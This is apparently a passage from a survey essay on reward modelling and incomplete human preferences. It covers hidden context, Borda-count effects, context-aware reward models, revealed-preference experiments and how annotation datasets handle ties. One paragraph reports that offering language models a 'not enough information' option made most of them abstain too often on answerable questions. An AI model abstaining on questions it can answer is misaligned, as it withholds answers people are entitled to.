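Wu also shows that statistical tests can detect flipped labels even when only 10% are flipped, but the tests need either several reward models or a reference model trained on clean data. When labels depend on the question, it is unclear what would count as clean data.

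### Context that the reward model never receives

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's answer but is missing from the reward model's inputs. Examples include how the question was asked, the annotator's identity, the criterion they applied and random variation in their judgment.

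Their main theorem describes what a Bradley–Terry reward model learns in such cases. If labels are unlimited and spread evenly over all pairs, the reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by how often it beats the others on average. This can put the loser of a pair ahead of the winner. Suppose that 55% of labels come from a frame in which everyone ranks three responses A, B, C, and 45% from a frame in which everyone ranks them B, C, A. These are the results:

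- A beats B in 55% of labels and beats C in 55%, an average of 55%.
- B beats A in 45% of labels and beats C in 100%, an average of 72.5%.
- C beats A in 45% of labels and never beats B, an average of 22.5%.

The reward model therefore scores B above A. The best-fitting scores differ by about 0.53, which predicts that people will pick B over A 63% of the time, although 55% of them picked A. The gap depended on how many labels each frame supplied when there were only two responses, and with three or more it also depends on which other responses are in the dataset.

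Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the reward model still ranks responses by their average value if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to the value of every response. This extends the result for random clicking errors to a whole set of responses. A frame effect doesn't meet this condition because it raises the value of some responses and lowers the value of others.

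When the condition fails, no method can reliably recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that reading about the grants lowers value by one unit for 80% of users and raises it by ten units for the other 20%. The average user gains 1.2 units, but 80% of the labels favour leaving the grants out. A comparison label records who preferred what, but not how much it mattered to them. Direct preference optimisation has the same limitation, as *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) explains.

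Anthropic's public dataset pools answers to two different questions. For half of the pairs, annotators picked the more helpful and honest response, and for the other half they picked the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer a request it should refuse. The reward model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, and the one trained on harmlessness did so for 3.7%. The model trained on both did so for 25.1%, even though half of its training pairs were labeled for harmlessness.

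As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues have the reward model predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that something missing from the inputs affects how people judge the response. In one version of the model, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. This drop let the researchers detect the mixture without knowing which question each annotator had answered.

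Ranking responses by the first percentile of the range penalises any response that some hidden context makes look bad. In another version of the method, this reduced the share of jailbreaks for which the harmful answer won from 32.1% to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. Caution makes sense here because one of the two questions was about harm. It makes less sense if people prefer one explanation of photosynthesis when choosing and another when rating, because a low percentile would favour whichever explanation's score differs least between the two tasks.

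### Stating the context

A more direct remedy is to give the reward model the missing context. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, divide the task into two steps. The system first works out the context, such as who is asking and why, and then judges the responses for that context. They show that the error in the reward gap between two responses is at most the sum of two parts:

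error ≤ error when given the true context + change in the predicted gap from using the guessed context instead

If a reward model judges well once it knows the context, most of the remaining problem is finding out what the context is.

Pitis and colleagues tested whether reward models can use context by having GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which changing the context reverses which response is better. Without the context, nobody can do better than chance on these pairs. In one example, a user asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The better response discusses vitamins and the history of the dish if the user is a student in a nutrition class, but sales if the student is entering a business competition.

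Pitis and colleagues trained a reward model on such examples. It was right 51.1% of the time without context, 98.5% with a short criterion and 96.2% with a description of the situation. The model it was built from was right 86.7% of the time with the criterion and 74.9% with the description. A reward model can therefore learn to reverse its preference when the context changes which response is better. Accuracy would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the instructions given to GPT-4 Turbo favoured examples with a clear answer.

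Results on human labels were more modest. Pitis and colleagues took 1,000 comparisons by users of the Arena site and had GPT-4 guess a context for each. Their reward model's accuracy rose only from 77.2% to 78.1% with these contexts, which suggests that a plausible guess at the context is much less useful than knowing it. Accuracy reached 90.9% when GPT-4 could see which response the user had picked before writing the context, but a context written that way can reveal the answer.

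Some models also ignored the context they received. In one test, the prompt included instructions to score poor responses higher because the user wanted bad examples. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 still favored the originally preferred response in 69.8% of the Arena pairs, and GPT-4 Turbo did so in 39.3%. A judge that followed the instructions would have done so in close to 0%.

A longer description of the user makes the task harder. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave six reward models and AI judges a profile of about 200 statements about a user's values and four about preferred style. The best picked the right response no more than about 75% of the time. Accuracy was above 99% when the profile contained only the relevant statements, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly with this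 shorter profile. When a user's values and preferred style pointed to different responses, the models tended to follow the style.

Examples can replace a description of the preference to apply. The reward model in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) receives a few labelled comparisons along with the pair it has to judge. With more examples, it followed reversed preferences with up to 89% accuracy, even when the examples favoured harmful or dishonest responses. An ordinary reward model can't adapt this way after training. Whoever supplies the examples therefore determines which responses the model treats as good.

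These methods suit preferences that depend on the situation of use. The student in the nutrition class and the one in the business competition need different essays, and a chatbot can often find out which of them it is talking to. A frame, however, is part of the annotation task. If the reward model's input includes whether annotators chose between two answers or rated them separately, it can learn a gap of 0.85 for direct choices and −0.62 for ratings. But a chatbot user does neither, and the labels don't show which gap is right for that user, so the developer still has to decide which to use. This is better than letting the mix of choices and ratings in the data determine the gap.

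### Which answer is the preference and which is the bias

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone, however much of it is observed, can't reveal which of a person's answers come from preference and which from bias. The paper describes a person as a reward function, which specifies what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions and has to infer both.

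For any behaviour and any reward function whatever, some planner connects the two. Three extreme accounts fit everything a person does:

- The person wants nothing in particular and just behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and is perfectly rational.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and is perfectly irrational.

More observation cannot rule out any of these accounts, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. An AI that picked the wrong account could do great harm through actions that would serve the person if that account were right.

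Scientists usually deal with problems like this by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and find that this doesn't help. Any program that describes a person's wants and biases can be used to compute what the person does. A few more lines turn that behaviour into any of the three extreme accounts, so none of these is much longer than the sensible account. The sensible account is probably longer than the extreme ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. For instance, an irrelevant number may influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible account is longer but don't prove it, and the whole result assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language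 in which the sensible account is short.

The extreme accounts are absurd, but the example of choosing and rating has the same structure with more believable accounts. Annotators may really prefer A, and rating the responses separately hides its advantages. They may really prefer B, and direct choice draws attention to something superficial about A. Or they may have no preference until someone asks. All three accounts predict the 70% and 35% figures, but the developer should favour A under the first, B under the second and neither under the third.

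To decide between such accounts, an observer needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People make them constantly, for example when they assume that someone who walks into a glass door didn't want to. Because people often agree about each other's mistakes, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions an AI might be able to use. However, these judgments also vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions.

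The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people pick the better response more often than not. This is enough to identify a ranking when there is only one way of asking. But if two ways of asking produce opposite majorities, and the two responses are not equally good, then one majority has picked the worse response and the assumption fails.

An observer can also make stronger assumptions about how people choose, as *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) does for choices from menus of two and three options. Under the paper's model, the direction in which adding each option shifts the odds between the other two reveals how the person ranks all three. Each of the six possible patterns of shifts corresponds to one of the six possible rankings. The method therefore uses context effects, which are a problem for Bradley–Terry, as evidence of preferences. But the inference depends on the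 model being right, and someone with a different theory of choice could infer a different ranking from the same data.

Evidence about how someone reaches a decision can help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as though his is even stronger, and she stays in. She may be trusting her cards and trying to win money, or trusting Bob's confidence and trying to lose to him because she hopes to charm him. If we could see that her decision depended only on the cards, we would conclude that she wanted the money. We would still need to know which part of her thinking represented the cards, which is easy to find in a labelled computer program but hard to find in a brain.

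The theorem shows that learning what people want requires some assumption from outside the data. It doesn't show that such learning is hopeless, though it is sometimes read that way. Many of these assumptions are uncontroversial. For example, if people who see each dinner set alone prefer the one with the broken plates removed, we can assume that they don't dislike extra plates. No assumption is as obvious for choosing and rating.

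### Would a better model of noise be enough?

Instead of assuming a single error rate, a richer model could allow for some pairs being harder than others, some annotators being less careful, and each frame adding its own bias. These models are often worth using, but what they can recover depends on what the developer recorded.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices reveal only the average preference for each pair, not the reasons for it. An even split could come from random errors, from two groups with opposite preferences or from people who have no preference but must answer anyway. A developer might want to average out the noise in the first case, train different models for different users in the second and ask a better question in the third. All three cases produce identical data, so no statistical test on these labels can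 distinguish them. The proof doesn't rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, so using a more flexible one wouldn't help.

*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) also notes that choices between two options don't uniquely identify how hard each comparison was unless the researcher adds assumptions. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) fits a scale to reward differences but does not assume that this scale measures annotation noise. Its analysis shows that variation in response length can affect the fitted scale even when people's preferences are equally strong.

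Asking the same annotator twice helps measure how much annotators persistently differ. Saravanan and colleagues show that the measure is how much more often two annotators disagree with each other than one annotator disagrees with themselves. (Letting annotators decline to choose separates out those who had no preference.) But repeated answers don't identify a frame effect. In the earlier example of choosing and rating, suppose half the labels come from each format and annotators are otherwise alike. If each annotator always answers in the same format, two annotators disagree 49.9% of the time and one annotator disagrees with themselves 43.8% of the time, so the frame effect looks like a lasting difference between people. If the format varies at random from one answer to the next, both rates are 49.9%, so the effect looks like noise.

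The developer therefore has to record the format of each label. A model can then include a bias for each format:

log odds of A in direct choice = g + b₁ = 0.85

log odds of A in separate rating = g + b₂ = −0.62

Here g is the gap the developer wants to know, and b₁ and b₂ are the biases. The two equations have three unknowns. If direct choice is unbiased, b₁ is zero and g is 0.85. If rating is unbiased, g is −0.62. If the biases are equal and opposite, g is 0.11. All three versions fit the labels perfectly, and more labels would only make the estimates of 0.85 and −0.62 more precise. Someone still has to choose among the three versions, though the richer model makes that choice explicit as a constraint on the biases.

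The constraint is easy to justify for some frames. Nobody thinks a response becomes better by appearing on the left, so it is reasonable to assume that the left-hand position gives either response the same advantage. If annotators pick A over B 70% of the time when A is on the left and 40% when it is on the right, the log odds are 0.85 and −0.41. The reward gap between A and B is their average, 0.22, and the advantage of the left-hand position is 0.63. A richer noise model solves this problem because people already agree that position should not affect the answer. They do not agree on whether to trust the response that wins a direct choice or the one that gets the higher rating when each is rated on its own.

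## What it means for a preference to be incomplete

An annotator who chooses one of two responses but rates the other higher may have incomplete preferences. A person's preferences are complete if, for any two options A and B, she considers A at least as good as B, or B at least as good as A, or both. If only the first is true, she prefers A. If only the second is true, she prefers B. If both are true, she is indifferent. If neither is true for some pair of options, those options are incomparable for her and her preferences are incomplete.

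Von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose theorem relies on completeness, conceded that it might be more realistic to allow for people who can neither rank two options nor call them equally desirable. In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann wrote that, unlike the other axioms, completeness was "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", meaning that even a perfectly rational person might violate it.

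Suppose a user shares their first short story and asks for an opinion. Response A is blunt about why the ending fails. Response B praises the dialogue and mentions the ending gently. An annotator who can't say which is better may be indifferent, or she may find the two responses incomparable because A is franker and B is kinder. She may also not know yet, perhaps because she skimmed the responses or needs to know whether the user plans to send the story to a magazine. In that case, more reading or information could give her a preference.

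Amartya Sen called incompleteness "tentative" when it comes from limited information and "assertive" when it comes from an unresolved conflict of values (recounted in Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022, *Choice, deferral, and consistency*). Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026, *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*) make a similar distinction for AI training. They note that developers usually discard pairs that people couldn't compare, whatever the reason.

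### The small-improvement test

Philosophers can rule out indifference by slightly improving one of the options. Say A+ is a version of A with a clearer example and a friendlier opening, and the annotator prefers it to A. If she were indifferent between A and B, she would also prefer A+ to B, just as someone indifferent between two £10 notes will take whichever one comes with an extra penny. So if she doesn't prefer A+ to B, she was not indifferent between A and B.

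The improvement has to be noticeable. In 1956 Duncan Luce pointed out that people can taste an extra spoonful of sugar in coffee but not an extra grain. An annotator might notice the improvement when comparing A+ with A but miss it when comparing A+ with a very different response.

Choices also vary at random, so one answer can't establish whether the annotator's preference is incomplete. Suppose she picks A over B 50% of the time and A+ over A 95% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gaps are zero and ln 19 (about 2.94), so she should also pick A+ over B 95% of the time. If she picks it only 55% of the time, no three Bradley–Terry scores can fit her choices. Incomparability would explain this, but so would a difference in how hard the pairs are to judge. A and A+ are nearly the same text, so it is easy to see which is better even if the difference in quality is small. A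 noise model that allows for this could fit the same choices with a complete ranking.

### Several scores instead of one

No single score can represent how this annotator ranks A, A+ and B, but two scores can. In a multi-utility representation, a person prefers one response to another exactly when the first scores at least as high on every scoring function in a set and higher on at least one. If the two functions score frankness and kindness, in that order, A might score (3, 1), A+ (3.2, 1.2) and B (1, 3). A+ beats A on both scores, so the annotator prefers it. B is kinder than A and A+ but less frank, so it is incomparable with both.

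Few people would insist that a response must win on every quality before they prefer it. The functions in the set can instead be different ways of weighing the two qualities. If w is the weight on frankness, a response's overall score is

w × frankness + (1 − w) × kindness

Suppose the annotator considers any weight from 0.3 to 0.7 reasonable. These are some of the resulting scores:

| Weight on frankness | A | A+ | B |
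|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

A+ is ahead of A at every weight, but B is ahead of both at 0.3 and behind both at 0.7. A person with a single weight can't be in this position. At a weight of 0.5, for example, A and B tie, so the small improvement puts A+ ahead of B.

The range of weights also determines how much A must improve before the annotator prefers it to B. With weights from 0.3 to 0.7, both of A's scores would have to rise by 0.8. With weights from 0.45 to 0.55, a rise of 0.2 is enough. An annotator with this narrower range would prefer A+ to B, so the small-improvement test would not reveal that A and B are incomparable for her.

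Aumann dropped completeness from utility theory but kept the other axioms. In 1962 he proved that, with a suitable continuity condition, some utility function still gives a higher number to whatever the person prefers. But a higher number does not imply a preference. For example, the scores at a weight of 0.5 correctly put A+ above A, but they also put A+ above B, which the annotator does not. A reward model gives each response a single number, so even at its best it will add rankings that she doesn't have.

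In 2002 Efe Ok gave conditions under which several utility functions together represent incomplete preferences exactly, so that the person has a preference whenever the functions agree and only then. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Ok proved a result for lotteries in 2004. They assumed continuity and independence, which means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one doesn't change how they rank. There is then a set U of utility functions such that the person considers lottery p at least as good as lottery q exactly when

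expected value of u(p) ≥ expected value of u(q), for every u in U

The theorem also shows that this set is essentially unique. It shows only that people's preferences have the same structure as if they carried several scores in their heads, not that they actually do.

Preferences can also be incomplete because a person's beliefs are imprecise. In Truman Bewley's theory, the person has one utility function but a range of probabilities. Suppose blunt criticism is worth 10 if the user can take it and 0 if not, while gentle criticism is worth 5 either way. The annotator should prefer the blunt response if the chance that the user can take it is above 50%. If she can say only that the chance is between 30% and 70%, she can't rank the two. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) distinguishes this indecisiveness in beliefs from indecisiveness in tastes. Information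 about the user can resolve the annotator's doubts about whether the user can take blunt criticism, but not about how much frankness matters.

### Telling indecision from indifference by what people choose

An annotator who has to choose between A and B will pick one even if their preferences don't rank the two. Danan (2005) points out in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that someone with complete preferences could have made the same pick. But Eliaz and Ok (2006) showed in *Indifference or indecisiveness?* that choices from several lists of options can distinguish incomplete preferences from complete ones.

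An annotator's choices can show that she is not indifferent between two options, because equally good options are interchangeable. If A and B are equally good, anything that beats A also beats B. Suppose she would accept either option when offered A and B, or A+ and B, but only A+ when offered A+ and A. A+ beats A but not B, so she is not indifferent between A and B.

Standard theory rules out this pattern with the weak axiom of revealed preference. If she would accept A when B is available, she must also accept A from any longer list that includes it, provided she would accept B from that list. Yet from a list of all three responses, she would accept A+ or B but not A. Under Eliaz and Ok's weaker axiom, she must accept an option if it isn't inferior to any of those she accepts. A is inferior to A+, so she may reject it.

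To apply this test, a researcher needs to know every option a person would accept. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants could select several options from each list. Nearly 60% of the participants fitted a model of stable preferences that allowed for indifference, incomparability or both.

A comparison label records only one pick. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that someone forced to choose between incomparable responses will appear irrational to an AI system that learns from her choices, because she may pick A on one occasion and B on another. (She might also fall for a money pump, swapping A+ for B and then B for A, unless her way of choosing prevents it.)

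### Is there a ranking to find?

Philosophers usually ask whether one option is better than another, rather than whether someone prefers it. They disagree about why slightly improving one option sometimes doesn't settle which is better.

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), took this failure as the mark of incommensurability, meaning that neither option is better and they aren't equally good, as may be true of a career in law and a career in music. Raz also argued that some relationships depend on a refusal to compare. People take well-paid jobs that keep them away from their spouse for a month, but many would be insulted by an offer of the same money just to stay away. Someone who weighed the offer would have misunderstood what marriage is. This is a strong argument about friendship and marriage, but it doesn't easily extend to AI responses, since nobody is insulted when asked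 which of two replies is better.

Ruth Chang agrees that "better", "worse" and "equally good" can all fail to apply, but thinks the options may still be comparable. She calls this fourth relation parity. Her main argument compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart was clearly more creative than a terrible painter, so the two are comparable. Suppose the painter improved in tiny steps until he was as creative as Michelangelo. Chang argues that no tiny step could make two comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. If neither is better and a small improvement shows that they aren't equal, they are on a par.

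The obvious objection is that similar reasoning would show that a man with no hair isn't bald, since losing one hair never makes anyone bald. Chang replies that we can settle borderline cases of baldness arbitrarily, whereas tossing a coin seems the wrong way to settle a hard choice between two careers.

Chang applies this view to AI design in *Human in the Loop!* (2024), where she criticises the assumption that one option must always be better than, worse than or equal to another. She wants AI systems to recognise hard choices and leave them to people, who can commit to one option. If she is right, an annotator who picks A over B may be making a commitment rather than reporting a ranking.

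John Broome argued in 1997 that the problem is vagueness. His argument can be applied to a long series of responses, from a useless version of A to a superb one, each slightly better than the one before. B is better than the early ones and worse than the late ones, and in the middle is a zone where neither seems better. It is hard to believe that one extra word could mark the edge of this zone, so its edges must be vague. For a response near the upper edge, it is false that B is better, but not quite false that the response is better. Broome thinks this asymmetry makes the response better than B, which would put it outside the zone. He concludes that a zone of true incomparability can't have vague edges, and that the whole zone is therefore vague. Critics such as Erik Carlson reject the step from the asymmetry to "better", because the response might instead be incomparable with B.

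On Broome's view, each weight from 0.3 to 0.7 is one way to make "better" precise, and each gives a complete ranking. One of the two responses is then at least as good as the other, but there is no fact about which one.

A simpler explanation is that a ranking exists and we don't know it. Donald Regan defended the view that all values are comparable, and Johan Gustafsson and Nicolas Espinoza argued in 2010 that the small-improvement test can't exclude ignorance. Suppose one weight between 0.3 and 0.7 is correct and the annotator considers them all equally likely. She then gives A a 50% chance of being better than B, and A+ a 62.5% chance, so she still doesn't know whether A+ is better. However, her expected score for A+ is 2.2 and for B it is 2, so if she has to choose she should take A+. Ignorance can therefore explain why someone won't say that A+ is better, but not why a careful person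 would choose B as readily over A+ as over A.

Against the ignorance view, Chang argues that people sometimes know everything relevant to a comparison. A person who tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea may find that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly better tea doesn't change this, and it is hard to see what she could be missing. The argument is convincing when an annotator judges which reply she would enjoy more, but less so when she judges which reply would help a stranger, because that depends on facts about the stranger that she may not have. A developer has good reason to separate these cases, since more information could produce a ranking in the second case but probably not in the first.

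### Paying to postpone a choice

Economists have tested completeness by letting people postpone a choice. In experiments by Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer, participants chose between a sure payment and a lottery with two equally likely prizes, either immediately or at a second session a week later. Committing immediately earned a small bonus, so people who were indifferent had no reason to wait. *Are preferences incomplete?* (2004) reports that two-thirds of the participants whose choices fitted its theory showed some incompleteness, with an average of about 17% on its measure. *Are preferences complete?* (2006) reaches the same conclusion. But someone with complete preferences might also wait because she expects her tastes to change within a week.

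Costa-Gomes and colleagues showed participants 26 lists, each with two to five real headsets at similar prices. One group had to choose from every list, while the other could postpone a choice for a fee of £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second. Of those who could postpone, 35% did so at least once, and they postponed on about 12 lists on average. Choices never contradicted one another for 71% of the group that could postpone, compared with 57% of the group that had to choose.

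The 14-point gap probably overstates the benefit of postponing, because people who skip lists have fewer chances to contradict themselves. When Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the share of random choosers who would also have been consistent, the gap fell to about 4 points. A separate experiment with lotteries found no significant overall difference in consistency. The evidence that indecisive people benefit is stronger. Among participants who scored high on a questionnaire about indecisiveness, 78% were fully consistent when they could postpone, compared with 47% when they couldn't. Decisive participants were about equally consistent either way.

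People don't seem to postpone mainly to save effort, since they did so no more often when the list was longer or when they were near the end of the session. Postponing doesn't always indicate incomparability either. In the first experiment, 58 people, more than a third of those who could postpone, did so even when the list contained only one headset. The researchers excluded these people from the analysis and acknowledge that postponing alone can't identify incomplete preferences.

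### Saying "I don't know"

A more direct method is to let people answer that they don't know which option they prefer. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, had 639 people compare gambles that depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank them exactly the same or say they didn't know how they ranked them. The researchers estimated each person's preferences from these answers and paid them according to what they would probably choose from a new pair. The researchers ignored "don't know" answers when making the estimate, so participants had a reason to give one when a guess might make the estimate less accurate.

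In this experiment 39% of participants said at least once that they didn't know, but they did so for only 2% to 3% of comparisons. They distinguished not knowing from being indifferent. When a gamble was paired with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. Pairs that people couldn't rank also had less similar payoffs than pairs they ranked equally.

However, people also say "don't know" when they lack information or want to save effort. Nielsen and Rigotti gave another 200 people some pairs of gambles with hidden payoffs. When two gambles paid the same amount for one outcome and different unknown amounts for the other, 36% of answers were "don't know". When the payoffs were long algebraic expressions, about half were. Neither result requires a conflict of values. In the main experiment, people took 10.5 seconds on average to say they didn't know and 8.8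 seconds to state a preference. This suggests that they weren't using "don't know" as a shortcut, though the difference was not quite significant. But people would also be slow if they had a preference and weren't confident about it.

Nielsen and Rigotti also forced the same participants to choose one gamble from each of the same pairs. These choices contradicted 14% of the preferences participants had stated. If every such reversal is a sign of incompleteness, 98% of participants had incomplete preferences. That figure is too high, because people also reverse preferences by mistake. Someone with a 5% chance of accidentally reversing each of 45 preferences would have a 90% chance of at least one reversal. Even when one gamble paid more whatever happened, participants ranked it higher only 89% of the time.

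The pattern of reversals is more informative, because the pairs that some people said they couldn't rank were the ones that other people tended to reverse, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 in the two sets of questions. This fits incompleteness, but it would also happen if people could rank the options and found them nearly equal.

### Leaving the choice to chance

Researchers can repeat the small-improvement test many times by letting people randomise their choices. In Cettolin and Riedl (2015), *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, participants chose between two urns of red and black balls and won €15 if a ball of their colour came out. They knew the mix in one urn but not in the other. Over 21 questions, the known urn went from all red to all black in steps of five balls, and participants could always leave the choice to a random device. Someone who is indifferent when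 the known urn offers a 50% chance should prefer it at 55% and the other urn at 45%, and so should randomise at most once. About half of the participants randomised several times.

When the choice was between a lottery with known chances and a sure payment, hardly anyone randomised more than once. This suggests that the unknown mix caused the indecision, rather than doubt about how much risk to take. That is hard to reconcile with Danan and Ziegelmeyer's results, since their participants were also comparing lotteries with sure payments. Nielsen and Rigotti's evidence also points towards tastes as a source of indecision. When they told people the exact probabilities, 37% still said at least once that they didn't know, nearly as many as before.

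Some people may randomise because they like to hedge. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) therefore ran a second experiment in which randomising could cost a little money. Of those who had randomised repeatedly, half never paid and about a third always did. People who pay presumably want to randomise, while those who refuse may be unable to rank the urns.

Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, tried to separate these explanations more strictly. They had 218 people bet on which of two shapes was larger, with the option of randomising between the bets. Participants also stated the known chance of winning that they valued as much as each bet, either as one number or as a range. Some combinations of answers are impossible for anyone with a complete ranking, even someone who likes to hedge. People randomised in 63% of rounds. Indifference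 could explain 32% of these cases and a taste for hedging another 38%. Halevy and colleagues attribute the remaining 30% to incompleteness. Participants took slightly longer over answers that no complete ranking could explain, so haste is an unlikely cause.

This is the best evidence that indecision is more than indifference or a taste for hedging. But one shape really was larger, and everyone wanted to win, so participants were undecided because they didn't know which shape it was. Economists can call their preferences between the bets incomplete, although a philosopher would call this ignorance of a fact.

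One comparison in the experiment suggests that low confidence is not the whole explanation. Participants picked the larger of two squares 58% of the time and the larger of two rectangles 55% of the time, so the two tasks were about equally hard. Yet they valued the two bets as exactly even in 50% of rounds with squares and only 18% with rectangles. Their answers were also incompatible with a complete ranking in 28% of rounds with rectangles, compared with 19% with squares. Two squares can differ only in side length, while one rectangle can be taller and the other wider. People seem to respond differently when they have to weigh one dimension against another, even when they are about as accurate.

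The method of measurement strongly affects how many people appear to have incomplete preferences. According to Nielsen and Rigotti, about 10% of people showed indecision in experiments by Cohen and colleagues in the 1980s, in which the experimenter chose for anyone who answered "I do not know". In a 2015 experiment by Cubitt and colleagues, people could say they were unsure but still had to give a best estimate, and 87% said they were unsure at least once. Both figures come from choices about money. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that forced choices probably reflect people's tastes fairly well for simple gambles, but they expect more incompleteness when options differ in many ways, as two written responses usually do.

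## Learning from annotators who may answer that they cannot compare

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used people's comparisons of short video clips to train agents that controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. People could answer that two clips were equally good, or that they couldn't compare them. As Drago and colleagues explain, Christiano's team counted "equally good" as half a vote for each clip and discarded the pairs that people couldn't compare. Most datasets for training language models don't separate these two answers. In some, annotators can only state a preference, and in others a single "tie" option covers both answers.

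### What the datasets let annotators say

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA collected its dataset of about 40,000 pairs. Annotators rate each pair on a six-point scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They can also answer that neither response is valid, but NVIDIA removes the pair if any annotator does so. Each pair gets three to five answers. NVIDIA keeps the three that agree most and removes the pair if those three differ by more than two points. Otherwise, it rounds their average to a whole number.

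A pair can end up as a tie even though no annotator called it one. If two annotators slightly prefer one response and a third slightly prefers the other, the average is a third of a point, which rounds to zero. Wang and colleagues publish these pairs but exclude them when training reward models. The remaining annotations agree closely, at 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but this figure was calculated after the filtering, so it is weak evidence of how often annotators struggled to choose.

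The strength of stated preferences may also depend on who manages the annotators. One contractor handled three of the subsets, and most pairs in them had a clear winner. Another contractor handled the multilingual subset, where the results clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first contractor trained its annotators to give firmer judgments, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier.

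MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four annotations each, allows ties. Ties make up 26% of the annotations that *ResponseRank* (2025) uses, but it ignores them in both training and evaluation. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of Llama 3 also discarded pairs of similar responses.

Some researchers discard weak preferences too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, on a five-point scale that included "about the same". They favoured the same response in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it much better, but in only 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The researchers tested their models only on the strong preferences. This makes the test more reliable, but it leaves out the pairs for which representing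 people's uncertainty matters most.

A developer can also prevent conflicts between criteria by ranking the criteria in advance. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compares answers first on whether they rightly answered or abstained, then on faithfulness, correctness and completeness, and picks the winner by the first criterion on which they differ. This produced a winner in 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons, and the researchers discarded the rest as ties. Faithfulness always outweighs completeness under this rule, so incomparability can't arise. But because the developer has already made the trade-off, the labels no longer show whether anyone would have found it hard.

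Users of the Arena site declare a draw in roughly 30% to 40% of comparisons. Arena's rating system treats a draw as evidence that the two models are equally good and moves their ratings closer together. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on three datasets with four rating systems. Ignoring draws when updating ratings improved predictions of later results, including draws, by an average of 0.5% to 3% in relative terms, depending on the system.

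Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, but hardly depended on how close the two models' ratings were. This is good evidence that we can learn little from a draw about which model is better in general. The two responses may still have been equally good, since two models of very different ability can both name the capital of France. The most subjective prompts produced fewer draws, so incomparability is probably not the main reason people choose a draw, though some may choose it because they can't compare the responses.

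AI judges are not yet a good substitute here. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 judged Arena comparisons and called only 4.25% of the single-turn ones ties. But an explicit option to abstain can lead AI models to abstain too often. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave four models a list of stated preferences among 100 items and asked about pairs that the list settled. Adding the answer "not enough information to decide" made three of the four less accurate. The task tests logical inference rather than taste, but it suggests that developers should check how an AI judge uses such an option before relying on it.

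### What a forced choice does to A, A+ and B

Suppose annotators compare the earlier blunt response A, its slightly improved version A+ and the gentler response B, and must always pick one. Each of the three pairs gets 100 labels. A and A+ each win 50 times against B, and A+ wins 90 times against A. As in the small-improvement test, no assignment of a single score to each response can fit all three results.

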